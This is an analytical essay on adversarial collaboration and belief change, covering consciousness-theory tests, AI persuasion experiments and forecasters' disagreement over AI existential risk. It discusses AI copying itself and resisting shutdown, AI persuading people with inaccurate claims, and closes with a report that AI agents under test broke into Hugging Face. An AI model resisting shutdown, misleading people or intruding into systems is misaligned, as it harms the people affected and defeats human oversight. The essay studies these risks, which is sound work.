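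A more reliable measure is how each side's confidence in the disputed claims changes after the results. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, report that the two camps' confidence converged. People tend to overestimate how many faces in a display belong to an ethnic minority, and the camps disagreed about whether people overestimate even more when the group is also a minority where they live. A language model extracted the competing claims and proposed experiments, which the researchers then refined. The data showed that people do overestimate more in that case. The study had no comparison without the AI, so nobody knows whether the AI helped. The question was also narrow, and both camps could agree on what to measure.

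### Two theories of consciousness

Supporters of rival theories of consciousness have much less in common. Global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene helped develop, holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a certain structure of causes and effects within a system. Its supporters expect to find that structure mainly at the back of the brain.

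The Cogitate Consortium, a group set up to be neutral between the theories, agreed on predictions with both sides, registered them in advance, and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Its researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between half a second and one and a half seconds. In simplified form, the predictions and results were:

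| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what the person sees? | At the front as well as the back | At the back, with the front adding nothing | Both areas distinguished some kinds of picture, but the front held little about other details, such as which way a face was turned |
| When is the brain active? | In a burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | For as long as the picture is visible | Some areas at the back stayed active, while the front generally lacked the second burst |
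| Which areas synchronise? | The front and the visual areas, briefly | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is visible | The front and the visual areas did so briefly, but the back showed no lasting synchrony |

So each theory failed a test that its own supporters had accepted, but neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory emphasised the lasting activity at the back, and suggested that the electrodes were too sparse to detect the missing synchrony. Supporters of workspace theory emphasised the information at the front, and suggested that people may not have consciously noticed the moment when a picture vanished. Either reply could be right, and researchers could check the first with denser electrodes and the second with a task that requires people to watch for the disappearance. But both replies would be more convincing if the theorists had raised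 them before the results came in.

A separate collaboration, which also includes integrated information theory, has tried to plan for this problem. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) explain in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* that when theories are about rather different things, it is hard to find an experiment whose result they all predict. Some theorists have to add assumptions to make a prediction, and the test may then concern a peripheral part of their theory. If the prediction fails, they can blame the added assumptions.

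Robinson and colleagues propose running several experiments, each aimed mainly at one theory, and having each side state in advance how confident it is in each prediction. These confidence levels greatly affect how strongly a failed prediction counts against a theory. Suppose a theory's supporters are 95% sure of a result, their rivals think it as likely as not, and it doesn't occur. That outcome was ten times as probable on the rival theory (50% against 5%). If the supporters had been only 60% sure, it would have been 1.25 times as probable (50% against 40%), which is very weak evidence against their theory.

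After Cogitate's first results came out in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory, one of the theories it tested, pseudoscience. They complained, among other things, that the experiments had tested predictions only loosely connected to the theory's central ideas. People who think that won't change their minds about the theory, whether those predictions succeed or fail.

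### After a replication

Replications are a simpler case because they repeat an earlier experiment, usually with many more people, and the original study largely settles what to measure. McDiarmid and colleagues (2021) asked research psychologists for their views on certain effects before and after four large replication projects. The psychologists revised their beliefs about as much as they had said they would. McDiarmid and colleagues found no evidence that people with a personal investment in an effect revised less, or that people became more critical of a replication when it contradicted them.

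However, they revised less than Bayes' rule implies for someone who trusts the new results. Suppose a psychologist believes an effect size is 0.4, and a large replication finds zero. If she thinks the replication provides three times as much information as everything she knew before, her new estimate should be 0.1. If she moves only to 0.2, she is giving the replication and her old opinion equal weight. That is a mistake if she accepts the three-to-one weighting, but not if she doubts that the new team ran the experiment properly, in which case she should say what she doubts.

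These psychologists changed their beliefs more predictably than the adversarial collaborators seem to have, but the comparison is rough. McDiarmid's group asked for beliefs before and after the replications, while the survey of collaborators relied on their own accounts of what had happened. The replicated effects were also more specific than a theory of consciousness.

### Does a change of mind show that the better reasons won?

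If true claims persuade people much more often than false ones, then someone being persuaded of a claim is good evidence for it. Suppose advocates of true claims persuade 60% of their listeners, and advocates of false claims persuade 50%. The likelihood ratio is then 60/50, or 1.2. An onlooker who thought a claim was 50% likely to be true, and learns only that one listener was persuaded, should now think it about 55% likely.

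*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders, without being told which. Most of the conversations were about British policy questions. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had helped to choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They raised agreement with the position they were defending by 8.3 points out of 100, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, in which people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers did.

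The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the experimenters limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching. Under those limits, the AI also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

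Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People who had heard more inaccurate claims felt they had learned just as much as people who had heard fewer.

The experiment measured how good the persuaders were at changing minds, not whether they were right. It could hardly have measured whether they were right, because a policy question such as how high a tax should be is partly about values and has no agreed answer to score against. The experimenters also assigned the persuaders their positions, and if a persuader can move people 13 points towards any position, that success is not evidence for or against the position.

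The effects had also mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

AI persuasion can also move people towards what experts believe. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe either a conspiracy theory they believed or some other belief that most experts would reject. After a short exchange with an AI that used facts to argue against the belief, their confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Telling people they were talking to an expert, rather than an AI, made no significant difference. Facts can change such beliefs, which is encouraging, but the experimenters chose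 which way the AI argued, and Hackenburg's group cites other work in which AI talked people into conspiracy theories.

The people being persuaded in both experiments were lay people recruited online. A specialist is more likely to notice a false claim in her own field, and in an adversarial collaboration her opponent also knows the literature and wants to find her mistakes. A change of mind under those conditions is better evidence than one after fifteen minutes with a fluent stranger, though it is hard to say how much better. Specialists are also lay people when a dispute extends into someone else's field.

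An experimenter could measure how often the better case wins by taking questions with known answers, randomly assigning advocates to the right and wrong answers, and counting how many listeners each side convinces. This method doesn't work for a dispute that nobody can yet settle, but an onlooker can still ask whether someone who changed her mind was able to check the claims that persuaded her, and whether she kept her new view after hearing the other side reply.

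## Experts on advanced AI risk: what divides them and what debate has changed

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts the chance that AI will cause one at 99%. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts it below 1%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites both men to show how far apart prominent researchers are. The two men largely agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Nobody has built such a system, so neither man can point to a decisive test.

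### The premises behind the arguments

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the premises behind such disagreements in the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with researchers, entrepreneurs and critics of AI. They used almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks of AI, then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises. They included premises that a guest seemed to rely on without stating them, and sorted all the premises into five types:

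| Type | What it is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | How things are or have been | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs |
| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will arrive gradually |
| Causal | What leads to what | Well-behaved AI systems can stop rogue ones |
| Definitional | What a term covers | A claim that nobody can test is not science |
| Evaluative | What is good, bad or required | Extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof |

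On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs, and classified the conclusions as incompatible in 82% of them. They then looked for clashing premises, and counted each clash as a root of the disagreement unless it would disappear if the speakers settled another one.

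| Type | Average share of premises | Average share of roots |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | about 5.5% | about 4% |

The guests stated many facts but rarely disputed each other's. About two thirds of their root disagreements were about causes and forecasts. Twelve speakers made the most common pessimistic argument, that a superintelligence would pursue goals that have no place for humans. Ten optimists replied that nobody has a credible way of building one soon. Others said that AI will lack the drives that evolution gave to animals because people design it.

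The method can find disputes about values when speakers express them. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, told Fridman that such companions can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her measurements but objected that contact with real people is better. They disagreed about whether reducing loneliness with a machine is the right goal. On AI and jobs, however, forecasts made up nearly half of the roots of disagreement, because most speakers were arguing about whether new jobs will replace old ones as they did in the past.

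The percentages are uncertain for two reasons. Two doctoral students checked the models' extraction of 200 arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the later steps, in which the models identified conflicting premises and classified each conflict. The comparison also pairs guests who spoke years apart. A guest interviewed in 2018 had seen very different AI systems from one interviewed in 2026, and the two might have agreed if they had talked on the same day.

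### LeCun and Yampolskiy

LeCun argues that superintelligence will come gradually. In his view, engineers will first build systems about as clever as a cat and add safeguards as they go, much as they made jet engines safer over decades. He also thinks many groups will have capable AI at the same time, so people can use good systems against any that go rogue. He adds that people have always found countermeasures to new technology.

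Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to run without bugs for a hundred years or more while the system rewrites itself and hostile people try to misuse it. He thinks mathematical checks can make such software more reliable but can never guarantee that it has no bugs, and nobody could try again after an existential catastrophe.

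Koçak and colleagues list seven clashes between these arguments and trace them to three roots. The first is a forecast about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is a causal question about whether good AI systems could make a failure recoverable. The third is a factual question about whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to risks that allow no second chance. The other four clashes, including the one between the jet engine and the perpetual motion machine, depend on the forecast.

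This useful reduction could probably go further. In both the second and third roots, a claim of LeCun's conflicts with Yampolskiy's premise that there would be no second chance. If they agreed on whether people could recover from the worst failures, both roots would probably disappear.

Koçak and colleagues describe the three roots as specific, researchable questions. Researchers can test whether one AI system notices when another misbehaves. But if people recover from a hundred small failures, Yampolskiy can still say that the failure he fears is of a different kind, and LeCun can say that the recoveries are the best evidence available. They would then disagree about how far to extrapolate from those recoveries, and one more would not settle the question.

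### Values that nobody states

A speaker may leave out a value because it seems too obvious to mention. In the podcasts, 76% of conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise. Guests left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, compared with about 5% of their forecasts. An analysis of only what people said could therefore wrongly conclude that they share the same values.

Koçak and colleagues offer two defences. First, their method fills in missing premises and counts them. Second, in a project run by the Forecasting Research Institute, opposing experts who worked together for months also disagreed more about causes and forecasts than about morals.

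Neither defence is complete. The models add a premise when an argument needs it to make sense, such as "human extinction would be terrible", which LeCun and Yampolskiy both accept. Neither man's argument depends on how much medical progress he would give up to lower the risk by one percentage point, so the models can't supply that. The Institute's project mainly asked people how probable a catastrophe was, a question that Helen and Frank, the councillors who voted differently about the dam, would have answered the same way.

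The comparison of LeCun with Yampolskiy may itself contain a hidden difference of this kind. LeCun concludes that the risks are overstated and manageable, while Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Most of us think the risks of air travel are manageable, even though nobody can guarantee that flying will always be safe. LeCun's claim that the risks are manageable conflicts with Yampolskiy's conclusion only if "manageable" means zero risk. How much risk to accept is a question of practical value, and it is not among the seven clashes.

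Standards of evidence cause a similar problem. The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk from AI make no testable predictions, and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. The scheme classes his second premise as evaluative, although it concerns what we should believe rather than which outcomes are good. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not separate disputes about AI from disputes about what justifies a belief. The 11.1% may therefore mix epistemic and practical values, and some of the causal clashes may come from different standards of evidence.

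The study gives fairly good evidence that people who publicly debate whether AI could destroy humanity seldom argue openly about values. It gives weaker evidence that they would agree about what to do if they agreed on how likely that outcome is.

### Experts who have not met the arguments

Some experts may disagree only because they haven't heard the other side's case. In a survey, Field asked 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning how well they knew certain ideas and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers.

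Their answers formed two clusters. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People in the other cluster, which he calls the "uncontrollable agent" view, tended to think that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophes.

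Many of the experts did not know basic AI safety terms. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name, and just 21% knew it well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea that intelligent agents will tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival, whatever their final goals are. For example, a machine whose only goal is to make coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't make coffee when it is off.

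Experts who knew less about AI safety research tended to be less worried. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods of supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises.

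That would make persuasion more promising, since people can overcome unfamiliarity by reading. But knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at only 0.23 with rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The influence could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and are worried, may account for much of the correlation.

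Respondents could also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Few knew "instrumental convergence" well, but 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. The worried respondents, in turn, were slightly less familiar with some ideas from ordinary machine learning.

Field ran a direct test by giving each person one of four short passages to read. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or roughly 22 per passage, and a few minutes of reading is a weak treatment. The test doesn't show what would happen if sceptics studied the arguments for weeks.

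The survey also found some agreement that is easy to miss when the experts are divided into two clusters. Seventy-seven per cent thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that people overstate those risks. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts held both views. The views are consistent, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still think it deserves attention. However, Field emailed about 1,090 people and only a tenth replied, so experts with no interest in the subject are probably underrepresented.

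### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave experts and sceptics much longer. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate or biology. Others were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. They made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of specialists and superforecasters, and then in mixed teams, with incentives to share their most persuasive arguments. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts.

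Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, defends asking for numbers in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that people who make decisions about existential risks already rely on forecasts, their own or someone else's, even if they never say so. He doesn't think forecasting is the only way to approach these problems.

The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause one by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Neither group changed the other's estimates much. The specialists also thought extinction from other causes more likely than the superforecasters did, so the gap over AI, though by far the widest, may partly reflect a more general difference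 in pessimism.

The groups agreed more about the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. (AI systems reached that standard in 2025.) This five-year gap hardly explains why one group thought extinction eight times as likely as the other did.

Critics had several explanations for the failure to persuade. The blogger Scott Alexander thought many participants had never really encountered the case for AI risk, and that a few months was too little time to discuss it alongside a dozen other topics. Others complained that discussion dwindled, or that few of the experts knew much about machine learning. The Institute designed its next project partly to test these explanations.

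### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 22-person adversarial collaboration that the Institute ran in April and May 2023, this time only about AI. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasons well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

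For eight weeks, the two groups argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours, and the median concerned participant for 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

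| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap is clearer in odds. The median concerned participant's odds were about 330 times the median sceptic's at the start and about 210 times at the end. Raising the median sceptic's final estimate to 20% would take evidence about as strong as four independent alarms from the bridge scanner.

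Even this small convergence had little to do with argument. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, while some sceptics raised theirs and others lowered them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously after GPT-4, which was released just before the project began. Only one gave a reason that might have come from the discussions, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

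The two groups understood each other fairly well. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, each group's account of the other's position mostly matched what the other group said. So unfamiliarity can't explain most of this disagreement, even if Field is right that it makes some other experts sceptical.

The concerned group's own list of arguments included the claim that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics left this out when they listed the concerned group's arguments, as a reader noted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project. The sceptics' own list began with the opposite idea, that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

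The choice between these starting points can produce nearly the whole gap. Suppose a sceptic thinks extinction requires six separate steps, each with a one-in-three chance, which gives a total chance of about 0.14%. Someone on the other side thinks survival requires six separate safeguards to hold, each with a 96% chance. All six then hold about 78% of the time, which leaves a 22% chance of catastrophe. Both calculations are correct, and neither person uses an especially strange number. They disagree about which outcome happens by default.

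In 2025, the Institute's researchers published this project and a second adversarial collaboration in one article in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Koçak and colleagues, who cite the article to support their own findings, say the months of structured discussion it describes produced little convergence.

### Scoring a crux

In the 2023 project, the organisers asked the participants to look for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. Together they came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, everyone estimated how likely a "yes" was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the answer was "yes".

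The organisers could then work out what each person would believe after a "no". A person's present credence has to equal the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely each is. In an example of theirs, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would then raise her estimate to 28%. To be consistent, she must fall to about 15.7% if it doesn't happen:

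0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

One score, the value of information, measures how much Alice expects to learn from the answer. An event scores low if it would change her forecast a lot but she thinks it almost certainly won't happen, or if it is likely but would barely change her forecast. To make scores comparable, the organisers divided them by the score of a question whose answer would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe would occur. Alice's question scores about 2% of that maximum, which was typical of the questions that ranked high with the concerned group.

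Another score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. Suppose Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction would be 90% likely if AI caused a sudden economic boom, and very unlikely otherwise. Alice gives the boom a 1% chance, and Bob gives it 44%. Whether the boom happens would be an almost ideal crux, because they would agree as soon as they knew.

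The participants found nothing like it. One of their best questions was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median answers were:

| | Chance of a "yes" | Chance of catastrophe after a "yes" | After a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
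| Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |

These are medians of separate answers, so they don't fit together exactly. To score the question, the organisers compared individual sceptics with individual concerned participants. For the median pair, they expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think she is more than 10% likely to raise her estimate to 1% or higher later, because that would imply a current estimate above 0.1%. So sceptics with very low estimates can't expect to raise them much. Another part is timing, since a question that resolves in 2030 leaves seventy years in which things could still go well or badly.

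The participants may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists being shut down. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture something harmless that only technically meets the definition. Each would then be giving a reasonable estimate of a different event.

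The 5% figure understates how far a "yes" on the METR question would move the sceptics. A "yes" would raise their median estimate from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase, and cut the ratio between the two groups' odds from about 330 to about 33. The expected effect is small mainly because the sceptics thought a "yes" so unlikely. The organisers also asked about one crux at a time, so nobody knows how far the sceptics would move if several of these events happened together.

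Some commonly debated questions turned out to be poor cruxes. The median person in each group would learn nothing about existential risk from seeing whether AI speeds up American economic growth by 2030, or whether the government requires tests before companies release AI models. The sceptics cared about evidence on new technologies that could kill everyone and on real cases of AI seeking power, while the concerned group cared more about evidence on progress in alignment, the effort to make AI pursue what people want.

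Such answers can be unstable. One question asked about "escalating warning shots", two events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median answer was that such events would raise the chance of existential catastrophe from 23% to 37%. In a more careful version, with about an hour for each question, the answer was that they would lower it to 17%. Perhaps people realised that early disasters might frighten governments into acting. Different people may also have answered the two versions. People who say what would change their minds are making a forecast, and it may be wrong.

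### Waiting for friends to change their minds

For the median sceptic, the most informative question was whether superforecasters as a group would become more worried. Her estimate would rise to 1% if they did and fall to 0.02% if they didn't. For the concerned group, one of the best questions was whether respected alignment researchers would become less worried. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6% if they did and rise to 32% if they didn't.

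Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably more than conformity. If people whose judgement you trust change their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something important. Elga and Christensen recommend reasoning this way about peers, but each group did so mainly about its own side. The answer about alignment researchers had no value for the median sceptic, as if those researchers' opinions were not evidence about AI.

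This resembles what Ann does when she decides that Beth is not her peer on abortion. The sceptics can say that alignment researchers chose their careers because they were already worried. The concerned participants can say that superforecasters earned their reputation on mostly political questions about the next year or two. Both points are fair, but when each side discounts the other's experts, their disagreement no longer gives either side a reason to reconsider.

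It also suggests that sceptics are the best people to persuade other sceptics. One superforecaster who became worried after studying the evidence might influence the others more than eleven alignment researchers could.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer on some questions about the longer term. The median probability that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about several bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being because of AI. The median probability of at least one of these was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned.

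The sceptics thought AI could do harm, but they expected slower change than the concerned participants did. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

This question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms than the main one. On a separate question about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were still 32% and 1%. Counting mass death as well as near-total extinction therefore did not bring the groups close while the deadline was 2100. The longer period probably did more to bring them closer, although the thousand-year question also counted misery without deaths.

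The agreement may be shallower than it looks from the numbers, as it was when two of Liang's card players both said 1/2 and learned nothing from each other. A sceptic who expects AI to do harm slowly, centuries after people have adapted to it, could reach a figure near 30% for completely different reasons than someone who fears a sudden disaster in the 2040s. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts a thousand years ahead.

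The difference in timing also affects what people should do now. Someone who expects machines to take over in 2450 can reasonably leave much of the work to later generations. Yet several sceptics thought the risk was too high even at their own low estimates. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Why so few people changed their minds

If the participants had a common prior and treated each other's forecasts as honest evidence, the two groups should have moved close together over weeks of exchanging forecasts. They stayed far apart, so at least one of those conditions failed.

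Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that it is hard to kill everyone. The concerned group started from what happened to many large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. It was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real examples.

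This sounds like Kuhn's picture of people who share epistemic values but weight them differently. It may also be close to what Lynch calls a deep disagreement, since it concerns method as well as facts. But readers of the Institute's summary raised a good objection. To show that the concerned group reasons differently, we would need to know whether its members also trust long arguments on other subjects. If they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they like.

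Another reader suggested that the difference comes from the positions the two sides have to defend. A sceptic can point out that no technology has wiped out humanity. Anyone who expects a break with history has to explain how it would happen, which takes several steps. A third reader accepted this but thought it did not help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. That is a fair warning, though it leaves open how much more often they are wrong than the assumption that the future will resemble the past. The two sides could look into that by collecting old forecasts of both kinds.

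The tournament's organisers offered the less flattering explanation that people may look for evidence confirming their views, especially when they don't expect anyone to prove them wrong for decades. The organisers pointed out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people would be.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Someone who honestly believes that AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses humans would also make ordinary forecasts for next year and extreme ones for 2100. It is harder to explain in this way why concerned participants overestimated other people's worry. Their overestimates suggest that some of them had spent too much time with people who agreed with them, though this could happen without any wish to avoid embarrassment. The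 sceptics could also expect to wait decades before anyone proved them wrong about 2100.

The choice of participants probably explains a good deal of the 2023 result. The sceptics had already been through four months of argument in the tournament and still put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. Anyone persuaded by then was no longer eligible. The organisers chose concerned participants whom they expected to put the chance above 10%, some of whom worked professionally on AI safety. Two groups chosen for their strong disagreement were likely to go on disagreeing, so the result tells us little about undecided experts.

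The format may have mattered as well. The participants met online, and the concerned group spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics. The organisers asked them to focus more on finding cruxes than on persuading each other. The organisers have since wondered whether a few people who work well together would make more progress if they met in person, with researchers to help them.

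The project also had no comparison group. GPT-4 was new and AI was constantly in the news, so some participants would probably have changed their forecasts even without taking part. A better test of persuasion would recruit undecided experts, randomly assign half to weeks of discussion with both sides, and ask the other half only to follow the news.

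## New evidence and joint action in the AI risk dispute

People who joined the 2022 tournament can now compare some of their forecasts with what happened. AI has also improved a great deal since the sceptics and the concerned participants argued for eight weeks in 2023, which may have changed the minds of people the debate did not persuade.

### Forecasts that came due

By the middle of 2025, the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four advances in AI, all of which occurred:

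| Advance | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The same improvements in language models probably produced all four advances, so together they are much weaker evidence for the experts' view of AI progress than four independent advances would be. If they had been independent, multiplying the ratios between the groups' probabilities would favour that view by about 65 to 1.

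The experts did worse on green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, but were more accurate only on AI. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

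A person's accuracy also had almost no correlation with her views on long-term risk. Christensen thought his two meteorologists should compare their records, but here the records are about equal. So neither side can dismiss the other as worse at forecasting or use its own record to show that it is right about 2100.

Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. The sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly would therefore have worked well in the tournament as a whole, but badly on AI. The two sides disagree partly about whether AI belongs with the other questions.

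### What forecasters had changed by 2026

The Institute also runs a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. For one question, respondents predicted how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8, agriculture is 9 and the rise of humans is 10.

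Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell by more than half because the superforecasters' average rose more. Individually, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer.

The superforecasters in this survey no longer expect slower progress than the experts. Both groups see an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The Institute defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

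These are forecasts of AI's power, and the Institute's post contains no estimate of extinction risk. A forecaster can expect a more powerful technology without expecting a more harmful one. About 70% of the superforecasters and 58% of the experts thought AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive. The question the 2023 sceptics found most informative, which resolves in 2030, was whether the tournament's superforecasters would put the risk at 5% or more. The superforecasters' median in 2022 was 0.38%, so it would have to rise about thirteenfold.

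Some well-known forecasters have changed their dates more than once. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. When they published it, their median dates for "strong AGI" were 2028, 2031 and 2031, respectively. By November 2025 they had moved these dates to 2030, 2035 and 2033, according to Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* announced that the group's dates had moved slightly earlier again.

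Other forecasters also changed direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks several named forecasters and finds that only one moved his date earlier during 2025, while everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. New evidence does change people's minds about when AGI will arrive. How dangerous it will be is a separate question, although someone who expects less time to prepare may also expect more danger.

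### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The sceptics of 2023 had asked for real examples of dangerous behaviour, and this was one.

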